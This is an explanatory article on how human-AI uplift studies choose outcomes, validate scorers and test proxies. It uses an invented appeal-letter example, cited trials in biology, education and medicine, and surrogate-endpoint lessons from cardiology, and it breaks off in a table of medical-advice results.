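# Outcome Measurement and Scorer Validation in Human-AI Task Evaluations

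## What does a human-AI task evaluation measure, and who or what does the scoring?

A human-AI task evaluation is a study that gives people a task, lets some or all of them use an AI system, and measures how well they do. It usually compares people who have the system with people who do not. Each group is called an arm, and uplift is the difference in human performance that access to AI causes. These studies are also called human uplift studies or, when access to the AI is randomly assigned, AI evaluation RCTs (randomized controlled trials). Uplift can be negative. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall that AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers by 20% in an earlier trial by their organisation, METR, which tests AI models.

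METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant worked on making the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing AI model further) run faster. Participants used one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, assigned at random, and each had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because both groups had AI, this figure measures the gain from one model over the other, not the gain over working without AI. The pilot scored the script's runtime, which can be timed directly, but most tasks are harder to score.

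### How it differs from a benchmark

A benchmark tests a model alone on a fixed set of problems. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes SWE-bench Verified, which gives a model reported faults from Python software projects and runs each project's own tests on the repair. Scores rose from 40% to above 80% in a year. A programmer who uses the same model still has to decide what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong and fit it into the rest of the code, and the benchmark doesn't measure how well the programmer does this.

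A benchmark also measures a model's level of performance, whereas a human-AI evaluation measures the difference from what people would have done otherwise. A model that drafts a good letter nine times in ten adds little for people who already manage nine in ten unaided. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift studies and say in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* that benchmarks alone predict downstream effects poorly. Human-AI evaluations give better evidence but are harder to repeat, because testing a new model requires recruiting new people.

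Regulators and companies have started to rely on these studies. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI models can sign, lists human uplift studies as an example of model evaluation. Signatories promise to put a model on the market only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations, but not of human uplift studies in particular. Developers' own safety policies often base thresholds on what a model enables people to do. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) criticize many of these thresholds for not specifying whether the people in the comparison already have AI help.

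Interest in these evaluations extends beyond safety. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 papers with causal evidence on AI in education, up from 20 in its March review. It offers the findings as guidance to education leaders but warns against generalizing them across American schools. A badly measured study can do harm here by creating false confidence or by leading to needlessly burdensome obligations, two risks that Paskov and colleagues identify.

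### From a person's need to an estimated effect

In the appeal-letter study, an invented example, participants write a letter of appeal for a family that a housing office has refused a benefit. Every participant gets the same file, which contains the refusal and the family's payslips. The refusal gives a case reference number and lists the family's income as above the limit. The payslips show that the office counted one month's pay twice. Half of the participants, chosen at random, write the letter with an AI assistant.

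The study could score the letter on an easy criterion, whether it states the case reference number, and a hard one, whether it gives a valid ground for appeal. A letter would meet the hard criterion by saying "You counted the March pay twice" but not by saying only "this decision is unfair and we need the money."

Five things have to line up before the study can report a result:

1. The user's need. The family needs the office to correct a wrong decision.
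2. The outcome, meaning the result for the user that the study sets out to measure. Here it is a letter that gives a valid ground for appeal.
3. The measuring instrument, which is the case file, the writing task and a rubric. A rubric is a set of written criteria that tell a scorer what earns which score.
4. The scorer, which is whatever turns a letter into a score.
5. The estimated effect. This is the share of letters that pass in the arm with AI, minus the share that pass in the arm without it.

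An evaluation can go wrong at the first step if nobody has defined the outcome precisely. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate four levels: the broad concept, a precise statement of it, the instrument, and the measurements. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a study that claims to measure "writing quality" by counting words or checking grammar, without deciding what quality means when an AI helps to write. In the appeal-letter study, the skipped step would be deciding that a "good letter" is one with a valid ground.

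Researchers disagree about how precisely a study should define its outcome in advance. Kelly and colleagues want a single primary outcome, which supports the main conclusion, named before the experiment begins. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on volunteers working through a test protocol, takes nearly the opposite view. It concludes that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, which should describe how AI changes what people do, partly because regulators and designers do not currently need one unambiguous go/no-go answer. That premise is hard to reconcile with the European code, which makes release depend on a yes-or-no judgment about risk. The code does draw on many kinds of evidence and accepts qualitative estimates, so detailed description is useful there. But it is hard to see how a study could answer a plain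 question such as "does this assistant help people appeal?" without first saying what counts as help.

The next weak point is the instrument. A proxy is an easier measure used in place of the outcome of interest. The reference number is a tempting proxy because a program can find it instantly. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses two of the psychologist Samuel Messick's terms for what goes wrong. In both, the "construct" is the attribute that a test sets out to measure. Construct under-representation means that the test leaves out part of the attribute, as a rubric would if it checked the reference number and ignored the ground. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something other than the attribute, for instance if raters reward smooth prose, which an AI assistant can easily produce.

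Which of these faults a study has depends on the conclusion it is meant to support. Suppose a participant pastes in the assistant's letter without reading it. The letter counts like any other if the study is measuring whether families end up with better letters, but its score is badly inflated as a measure of whether the participant has become better at writing appeals.

The task itself can also be too narrow. A study that found no uplift on an appeal that depends on a payslip could not rule out uplift on appeals that depend on medical evidence. Paskov and colleagues report the same worry about misuse research, where a study can test only a few of the routes open to an attacker.

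Scoring adds its own errors. Kelly and colleagues describe a researcher, enthusiastic about AI, who scores AI-assisted work more leniently when aware of which arm it came from. They also describe a rubric that raters interpret so differently that the noise hides a real effect. Scoring programs make mistakes too. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer tasks, which found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. A correct script saved elsewhere would fail.

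Even perfect scores can produce a wrong estimate of AI's effect if the comparison between the arms is faulty. People in the arm without AI may use it anyway, or the developer may update the model during the trial. In the trial that Becker and colleagues began in August 2025, a growing number of programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably pushed the estimated speed-up below its true value. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who volunteered. The team concluded that its new data gave an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping.

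Care at a later step cannot repair a mistake at an earlier one. Kelly and colleagues point out that a trial can prove that AI access caused a change in a score, but if the score is a bad measure of the intended outcome, the result is not evidence about AI's impact on that outcome.

### Three kinds of scorer

A human scorer is called a rater. An automated test is a program that checks work by fixed rules. An AI judge, also called an LLM-as-a-judge, autograder or autorater, is a language model that scores work, usually against a rubric. Anthropic's guide covers AI agents working without people, but it sorts scorers in the same way, and its description of their strengths also applies to human-AI evaluations.

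| Scorer | Good for | Weak at | In the appeal-letter study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | Fast, cheap, repeatable checks of specific conditions | Valid work in a form the rules did not foresee; matters of nuance | Searching for the reference number |
| AI judge | Open-ended work in large amounts | Giving the same verdict every time; accuracy, until someone has checked it against people | Reading every letter for a valid ground |
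| Human rater | Matters that need expert judgment; checking the other scorers | Speed and cost; experts are scarce | A benefits adviser reading for a valid ground |

The choice is less obvious than it looks in the table. A program can score even the reference number wrongly. If the file has "HB-48213" and a participant types "HB 48 213", an exact search fails a letter that any clerk could match to the case. This is a false fail, meaning good work scored as bad. If the program's result for the number were used as the score for the whole letter, a letter that quotes the number correctly but appeals against the wrong decision would be a false pass.

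What a scorer examines matters as much as what kind of scorer it is. Anthropic notes that an AI agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the scorer should check whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Its guide also describes an opposite case, in which the model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and failed the test as written, even though it had found a better solution for the customer.

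Teams often combine scorers. Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from manual grading to AI judges that use criteria from its product team and are periodically checked against human graders. Such a check needs a validation set, a group of items that both the scorer and a reference standard have scored. The score that the reference standard gives an item is its reference label, which the study treats as correct. Many sources call this label ground truth or the gold label, but it can be wrong. An Anthropic guide lists "gold standard quality" among the strengths of human graders, but also notes that experts may disagree about whether a piece of research is comprehensive.

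### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent scores are across raters, occasions or repeated runs. Scoring is less reliable when one adviser passes a letter that another fails, or when an AI judge changes its verdict on a second run.

Validity is harder to define. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) defines it as the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* follows the modern testing literature in attaching validity to the interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself. The second definition is more useful for human-AI task evaluations because the same score can be valid for one conclusion but not for another. For example, whether an appeal letter states the reference number is a good measure of whether the office can match it to a file, but a very poor measure of whether the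 appeal deserves to succeed.

People who run trials also use "validity" more broadly. Internal validity is whether access to AI caused the difference between the arms, and external validity is whether the result would hold for other people, tasks and settings. Both are separate from the validity of a score.

*SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating human-AI systems, warns that a measure can be reliable without being valid, and that this matters especially for socially constructed qualities such as creativity. It gives completion time as an example of something more objective. However, Becker and colleagues found their measurements of completion time unreliable for programmers who ran several AI agents at once.

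The appeal-letter study shows how far the two properties can diverge. Suppose two raters score twenty letters, ten from each arm, and pass any letter that states the reference number. (These figures are invented, and the sample is far too small for a real trial.) All ten letters written with AI pass, because the assistant's standard format puts the reference number at the top. Eight of the ten written without AI pass. The raters agree on every letter, and the study reports an uplift of 20 percentage points.

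Then a benefits adviser checks whether each of the same letters gives a valid ground. Three of the ten AI-assisted letters do, compared with four of the ten unassisted letters, because several participants let the assistant write a fluent complaint about unfairness and never opened the payslips. The uplift in letters with a valid ground, the outcome that matters to the family, is minus 10 percentage points.

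Neither more raters nor better training would have exposed the mistake. Anthropic advises that a good task is one on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. That is sound advice, but the reference number passes this test perfectly. Disagreement between scorers can reveal random errors, but not an error they all share. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that several indicators may agree because they share the same bias or convention. Their agreement supports validity only when someone can explain why they measure the intended property, and no such explanation exists for the reference number.

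## How should outcomes be chosen so that they reflect what users need?

A benefits adviser could have warned the appeal-letter team about the reference number before anyone wrote a letter. A team that chooses its outcomes well consults people with that kind of knowledge first. It decides whose needs count, asks those people what matters to them, and writes down how it expects AI to help. It then chooses primary and secondary outcomes, sets the smallest difference that would matter, pilots the task, and registers the plan.

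### Whose need counts

The people with a stake in an appeal letter want different things from it. Suppose the participants are volunteers at an advice charity. The volunteer is the user of the AI and may mostly want to finish the letter without much trouble. The charity, in the position of an employer, wants its volunteers to help more families each week. The family is the client and wants the housing office to correct its decision. The public pays for the office and gains nothing if its staff are overwhelmed by fluent letters with no valid ground for appeal. An assistant that produces a hopeless letter in three minutes might suit the volunteer and the charity, at least for a while, but it would fail the family and the public.

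Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, start their proposal for evaluating generative AI by separating the people involved into groups and giving each group its own goals. In their example, a hypothetical company is deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The groups are senior engineers, junior engineers, security engineers, managers and the people who will use the finished software, all of whom a standard evaluation would treat as "the developer".

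Users' needs sometimes conflict with the public's. Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees looked in some way at whether AI could help an attacker do serious harm. Participants in these studies stand in for the attacker, so better results for them are worse for the public.

The appeal-letter study should put the family first, because the letter is written to help them. Data can't settle this value judgment, so the best the team can do is state it openly before it has results to defend.

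### Asking the people concerned

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, describe a way to turn loose concerns into things a study can measure. Evaluators interview the people affected, hold workshops and read internal documents. They then group what they learn into named concepts and choose something observable for each. In their illustration, a rail operator wants to use AI to rank job applicants. Concerns about whether the tool saves staff time or creates extra work become "productivity", and concerns about whether it shifts liability onto frontline workers become "accountability". A language model can summarize policies and logs beforehand, but Holmes and colleagues think that informal workarounds and time pressure usually come to light only in conversation. The illustration shows how the method works, but not whether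 it leads to better evaluations.

For the appeal letters, the team would talk to families who have appealed, advisers and housing office staff. A family might say, "I just want someone to look at it again." An adviser can explain that an officer will look again if the letter points to a specific error. Together, these answers would lead the team to measure whether the letter gives a valid ground for appeal, an outcome neither the family nor the adviser would have suggested alone.

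Medicine has a more formal way of choosing outcomes. A core outcome set is the minimum list of outcomes that every trial on a given condition should measure and report. The COMET Initiative, launched in 2010, keeps a public database of these sets. A typical project begins with a long list of outcomes drawn from past trials and patient interviews. Patients and clinicians then score each outcome for importance, often from 1 to 9, in a Delphi survey of two or three rounds, and they see how the others scored between rounds. Doubtful items are settled at a meeting before anyone chooses instruments to measure the outcomes.

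Involving patients can change which outcomes are measured. In the early 1990s, rheumatologists agreed on a core set of outcomes for rheumatoid arthritis that included swollen joints, pain and disability. When patients joined the field's outcome conference in 2002, they pointed out that the set omitted fatigue, which many of them counted among the worst parts of the disease. The conference later recommended measuring fatigue as well.

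Much of this carries over to human-AI evaluations. Teams can agree on what to measure before deciding how to measure it, and they can give the people affected by the results a vote on that choice. A shared minimum set of outcomes would also let readers compare studies, which is hard now because, as Kelly and colleagues note, standard instruments for measuring AI's effect on human performance largely do not exist. Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues want shared libraries of tasks for a similar reason.

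The analogy has limits. Rheumatoid arthritis changes little from one decade to the next, while the way people use AI may change before a consensus project finishes. Patients know how tired they are, but a family may not know what makes an appeal valid, so expert advisers would need a larger say. Even with a core set, each trial still has to choose its own primary outcome.

### How AI should help, and on what task

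Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to state a theory of change before they collect data, describing the chain of events by which the AI should improve the outcome and the ways that chain could break. For the appeal letters, the participant gives the assistant the refusal and the payslips, the assistant notices that March appears twice, and the participant checks this and puts it in the letter. The chain breaks if the participant never shares the payslips, or if the assistant invents a housing rule and the participant believes it. Writing this down helps the team decide what to record, such as whether the assistant received the payslips. It would also have shown that the reference number was a poor choice of outcome, because finding it is not part of the chain.

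The task then has to let the chain operate as it would in real life. Task realism was one of the main worries of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed. One, who was working on a cybersecurity study, doubted whether the laboratory set-up resembled the networks that real attackers face: "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another said that misuse studies cover so few of the routes open to an attacker because researchers have to restrict them "in order to be able to study anything at all".

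Paskov and colleagues accept that narrow coverage is often unavoidable, but they consider it defensible only when researchers state what they have restricted and match the restriction to their question. Their interviewees suggested that, before launch, researchers ask domain experts and decision-makers how good a stand-in the task is and what they would conclude from each possible result. They also suggested measuring several aspects of performance and scoring the parts of a long task separately. Only 16 of the 53 people approached took part, nearly all at American institutions and only one at an AI company. The interviews show that practitioners recognize the problem, but not how much narrow tasks distort results.

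The appeal-letter study would be more realistic with blurred phone photographs of payslips instead of clean files. Adding cases that depend on medical evidence or a missed deadline would broaden its coverage. An adviser could say how often each kind of case comes up, and the team could choose its files in roughly those proportions.

### One outcome, a weighted score or several

Kelly and colleagues' framework adapts 33 guidelines from older experimental fields such as medicine and psychology. They say that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies. Under one guideline, the team fixes its definition of success, called the "overall evaluation criterion", before the experiment begins. The criterion can be a single primary outcome or, if the team justifies and registers the weights, a composite score that combines several measures. It should suit the decision that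 the study will inform. A team that changes the criterion after seeing the data should report the results under both versions.

One reason to choose a single main outcome in advance is that testing several raises the chance of a false positive. If AI has no effect and a study tests five unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A team that picks its main outcome after seeing the results will therefore often have a false positive to report. Choosing a single outcome also lets the team calculate how many participants it needs. The drawback is that the study's conclusion then depends on one measure, which may be too coarse or simply wrong.

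A composite suits decisions that involve a trade-off, because the team must say in advance how much of one outcome it would give up for another. However, the choice of weights can determine the result. In the twenty invented letters described earlier, AI raised the share that stated the reference number by 20 percentage points and lowered the share with a valid ground by 10 points. With equal weights, the composite shows a gain of 5 points. If the valid ground carries 80% of the weight, it shows a loss of 4 points. The gain becomes a loss when that weight passes two-thirds, and the team cannot learn from the letters whether the weight should be above or below that threshold.

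Mondal and Bhardwaj make the fullest case for keeping outcomes separate. They argue that evaluation should measure utility, which they define as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because of using an AI system. In their notation,

U = C_after − C_before,

where C is a list of measures, such as decision quality, retention and safety, for a particular user with a particular goal in a particular setting at a particular time. They would let a decision-maker weight the list into one number at the end, but only as a way of reporting, because "aggregation is itself a form of concealment." In the coding-assistant example, their invented scores are +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for junior engineers and −0.5 for security review. An average would hide the fact that the tool helps one group and harms the others.

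They base this position on 28 documented deployments in fields such as education, healthcare and software, where they found that good benchmark results often went with disappointing use. They propose four stages: list the people affected and their goals, define what improvement means for each, work out how AI might change these people's abilities over time, and then measure it. They answer the objection that this costs too much by arguing that failed deployments cost more, and that simulated users and cheap proxies could fill in between field studies. They concede that simulated users may have the same blind spots as the system under test, so they would first calibrate the simulations against data from real deployments.

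The formula subtracts users' results before they get the assistant from their results afterwards, so it also counts any improvement from practice. Suppose 40% of volunteers' letters give a valid ground before they get the assistant and 50% do a month later. The formula gives a utility of +10 points. But if volunteers who practised without the assistant went from 40% to 52%, the assistant lowered the share of letters with a valid ground by 2 points. Mondal and Bhardwaj do ask for a comparison between people alone, AI alone and the two together, which isolates the effect of AI. Separate results for each kind of user also require a lot of people. Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times the sample needed to test for the effect itself.

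A single primary outcome with a short list of separate secondary outcomes seems the best compromise for most studies. A composite makes sense when someone with the authority to make the decision is willing to take responsibility for the weights.

### A trial in which the choice of outcome mattered

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on the choice of outcome. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through a series of biology tasks without a teacher. Everyone could search the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. The preregistered primary outcome was completion of the whole core workflow. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

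By contrast, measures of progress tended to favor the AI arm, which had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 monitored steps. A statistical model estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. On one task, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner.

Which result matters depends on the question. Someone asking whether AI lets a novice carry out the whole workflow needs the completion rate, because a person stuck near the end hasn't completed it. Someone who wants an early warning has reason to look at how many steps people complete. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually, which is plausible, but the trial ended too soon to show it. The analysis of steps was also exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the outcome the team had committed to. Still, results for the registered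 partial milestones were in the same direction on all but one task.

AI may have helped participants even though the completion rates don't show it. The ratio between the two arms was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The team had planned the trial assuming completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without, a ratio of about 2.15. That ratio lies inside the interval, so the trial could not rule out the effect it was built to detect. So few people finished in either arm that there was hardly any room for a difference to appear, which is known as a floor effect.

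My reading would be different if the team had registered progress as the primary outcome, and so would the headlines.

### Secondary outcomes

Secondary outcomes show what a gain on the primary outcome cost, or why no gain appeared. In the appeal-letter study, the list could look like this:

| Outcome | Measure | What it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | An adviser's rating of how clearly the letter explains the error | A valid ground that a busy officer would miss |
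| Time | Minutes from opening the file to finishing the letter | Letters that are no better but take half as long |
| Effort | The participant's own rating, plus whether they opened the payslips | Participants who handed over the whole job |
| Harm | False statements in the letter; private details shared with the assistant without need | An appeal that could damage the family's case |

Kelly and colleagues want researchers to decide in advance which harms to look for, including loss of skill and over-reliance. Researchers should run the same checks on both arms, since people without AI also make false statements. They should report every harm they find, including those too rare to reach statistical significance. Under the guidelines, they should also score both arms on the same criteria, and should not add a criterion for polish after seeing that the AI-assisted letters are highly polished.

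### The smallest difference that matters

A study can find a real effect that is too small to matter. Kelly and colleagues therefore ask teams to set a threshold for practical importance before the analysis. The charity might say that the assistant is worth its price and the training time only if at least ten more families in every hundred get a valid letter.

That number determines the size of the study. If 40% of unaided letters give a valid ground and the team wants to detect a rise to 50%, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

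(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 385

participants in each arm, with one letter each. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when AI has no effect, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point gain. Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter risk of 0.5% for new claims about AI. This replaces 1.96 with 2.81 and raises the requirement to about 650. A charity that cared only about gains of 20 points could manage with 95 per arm at the usual 5%.

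The threshold also helps with interpreting the result. If the confidence interval for the uplift runs from −3 to +6 points, the assistant does not deliver the ten points that the charity needs. If it runs from −5 to +15, the study has not established whether the assistant does.

### Piloting and registering the plan

A pilot shows whether an outcome is too easy or too hard to reveal an effect of AI. If 28 of 30 pilot participants state the reference number without help, AI can add at most 7 percentage points, which is a ceiling effect. If only one of the 30 notices the duplicated payslip, the study risks the same floor effect that Hong and colleagues encountered. The team could make the payslips easier to read, but each simplification makes the file less like the ones families receive. It may be better to keep the hard file and record partial progress as a secondary outcome: whether the participant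 opened the payslips, spotted the mismatch and mentioned it in the letter.

Pilot tests can be misleading, especially small ones. Hong and colleagues ran pilot tests and consulted experts, but some tasks still turned out to be much harder for novices than expected, and another much easier. If 6% of novices can finish a task, nobody will finish it in about 54% of ten-person pilots (0.94¹⁰). In the rest, at least one person will finish, and the task will look easier than it is.

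Registration means posting a dated plan in a public registry before data collection starts. Kelly and colleagues ask teams to report every later departure from the plan and to label unplanned analyses as exploratory. For the appeal letters, the entry would name the primary outcome as the share of letters judged to give a valid ground by advisers who do not know which letters had AI help. It would also state the ten-point threshold, the sample size and the secondary outcomes.

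A registered plan can still change for good reasons. On the second day, when few people were meeting the requirement for moving on from the first exercise, Hong and colleagues eased it. They also lowered the success threshold for another task after the laboratory work had ended, but before they knew which participants had used AI. They disclosed both changes and their timing, so readers can judge whether either could have favoured one arm.

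### Performance with AI and performance afterwards

All the outcomes so far describe a letter that somebody writes with the assistant available. A charity that wants volunteers who can write appeals on their own needs a different outcome. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) separates a person's immediate output from their unassisted capability, which a study measures after taking the tool away. Research on learning has long made this distinction. People learn partly by struggling to recall things and correct their own mistakes, so a tool that removes the struggle may also remove some of the learning. Better output therefore doesn't show whether a person's unassisted capability has risen or fallen.

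Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, measured both. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. Students were randomly assigned to work either with any AI tool they chose or without AI. Everyone then took a test, and returned about a week later for another test and another essay, all without AI. The students allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test than the other group, which averaged 56.3%, and 5.1 points higher on the second.

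The quality of students' essays barely changed while they had AI. A week later, writing without it, the same students wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question than students who had never had it, although the difference in overall quality was too uncertain to count as a finding. A study that collected only the first essay would have reported almost no benefit.

How students used the AI seems to matter a great deal. Contractor and Reyes found from chat logs that 49% of AI users mainly worked with it, for example by asking for explanations, while 32% had it do the work. Essays by the second group were better by 0.54 standard deviations while they had AI, but by only 0.02 a week later. However, students chose how to use the AI, so differences in motivation could explain part of this.

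The main results are also less certain than they appear. Their p-values, 0.034 and 0.027, are above the 0.005 threshold that Kelly and colleagues recommend. Students with AI were also 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this could account for about a third of the immediate gain, which is a good reason to measure harms.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with 1,222 people, two with fraction problems and one with reading questions. Some participants had an AI assistant that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem.

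| Experiment | Solved alone: AI arm | Solved alone: no-AI arm | Skipped: AI arm | Skipped: no-AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, they screened people before anyone had AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in how often people skipped problems in that experiment was small enough to be chance.

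It is also unclear whether the final problems measured ability or willingness to try, because correct answers earned no extra money and skipped problems counted as unsolved. The test came minutes after the assistant was removed, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. Liu and colleagues' assistant could give a full solution to anyone who typed "answer?", and 61% of the people in the AI arm of the second experiment said they had used it mainly that way. Those people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the arm without AI. The students in Contractor and Reyes's study had two reasons to ask for an explanation, since they had new material to learn and received prize-draw tickets for correct answers.

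Other trials fit this pattern. Fan describes one with about a thousand high-school students, in which an ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later unaided exam by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores even more, with no detectable loss on the exam. Contractor and Reyes pooled results from 13 other randomized experiments with their own and found that learning improved by 0.18 standard deviations on average, but results varied widely and included losses. A team that cares about later performance has to measure it, because it can't safely assume either a gain or a loss.

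To find out whether the charity's volunteers have learned to write appeals, the team should give both arms a second file at least a week later and have them work without the assistant. The file should contain a different error, such as a child missing from the household. Volunteers who had learned only to look for duplicated payslips, or only to ask the assistant, would fail this test.

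## Can benchmark scores, simulated users, self-reports or activity counts stand in for the outcome?

It is expensive to bring volunteers back a week later for a second letter and to pay advisers to read every page, so a team short of money will look for something cheaper to measure. It could test the assistant alone on exam questions about housing law, have another language model play the volunteer, ask volunteers how much the assistant helped, or count the letters they send. These are all proxies, and medical researchers have spent decades working out when to trust a proxy.

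### The test a proxy has to pass

In medicine, a proxy of this kind is called a surrogate endpoint. Blood pressure, for example, stands in for strokes and deaths, which take years to accumulate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting such trials, defines a surrogate as something a trial measures instead of directly measuring how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". Researchers use a surrogate because they expect it to predict the treatment's effect on the target outcome, the one patients and doctors care about. Estimates of the share of trials with a surrogate as their primary outcome range from 20% to 78%, depending on the disease and the definition.

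The heart-rhythm trial CAST shows that a treatment can improve a marker and still increase deaths. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so drugs that suppress the extra beats were expected to save lives. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients took one of two such drugs and 743 took a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because the risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). *Proceedings of the 3rd annual Acute Cardiac Unloading and REcovery (A-CURE) symposium* pairs CAST with a trial in which both "good" cholesterol and deaths rose. In both trials, the marker predicted which patients would do well, but changing it did not help them.

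The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test. As *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* explains, Prentice wanted a surrogate to be associated with the true outcome and also to capture the treatment's effect on it. For a simple pass-or-fail outcome, with S for the proxy, T for the outcome and Z for the arm, the two requirements are roughly

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

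The first line means that the proxy helps predict the outcome. The second means that once you know the proxy, knowing the arm doesn't improve the prediction. *Informed decision‐making* sets out Prentice's own version, which uses rates of events over time and also requires that any effect on the proxy carry over to the outcome.

Suppose the appeal-letter team wants to avoid paying advisers, so it has a program check whether each letter quotes a figure from the payslips. The trial has 100 letters in each arm, and these are its invented results:

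| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Letters that quote a payslip figure | 40 | 80 |
| Of these, letters with a valid ground | 32 (80%) | 32 (40%) |
| Letters that quote no figure | 60 | 20 |
| Of these, letters with a valid ground | 6 (10%) | 2 (10%) |
| All letters with a valid ground | 38 | 34 |

With AI, the share of letters that quote a figure (the proxy) rises by 40 percentage points, while the share with a valid ground (the outcome) falls by 4 points. Yet the proxy correlates well with the outcome. Across both arms, 53% of the letters that quote a figure have a valid ground, compared with 10% of the rest, a correlation of 0.44. In the arm without AI, the correlation is 0.71.

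The proxy fails Prentice's second requirement. Among letters that quote a figure, 80% have a valid ground when the writer worked alone and 40% when the writer had access to AI. People working alone quote a figure because they have read the payslips and noticed something odd, while the assistant puts figures into almost any letter about income.

So a team has to validate a proxy in both arms. Old letters that people wrote without AI aren't enough, however strong the correlation. An adviser could read a random sample of letters from each arm, and the team could then compare letters across arms that have the same proxy result. Manyara and colleagues similarly recommend that medical trials that rely on a surrogate should consider collecting the target outcome as a secondary outcome.

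Prentice's test is very strict, and few proxies will capture an entire effect. Even a proxy that passes can mislead. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the test does not account for causes shared by the proxy and the outcome. This can produce a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves a proxy that is associated with better outcomes but still does harm.

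A looser approach is to check across many trials whether larger effects on the proxy have gone with larger effects on the outcome. A speaker at the A-CURE symposium suggested treating a change in a marker as a "probability signal" rather than a precise substitute. That seems sensible for human-AI evaluations too, but there are far fewer trials to learn from than in cardiology, and a new model may change the relationship between proxy and outcome.

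### Exam questions and simulated patients

Benchmark scores are an even more indirect proxy because no user takes part. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these scores predict what happens when people use the same models.

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being in one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led them to that choice. Three groups could each consult a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site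 such as the National Health Service website. They collected 600 responses from each group.

Doctors set the correct answers. Three of them revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the best course of action for each. Four others, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers pooled their lists. A participant passed by naming any one condition on the pooled list. A program matched the answers to the list, allowing for misspellings. The researchers tuned it on 200 responses they had scored by hand, and on those same responses it produced two false passes and two false fails.

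| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

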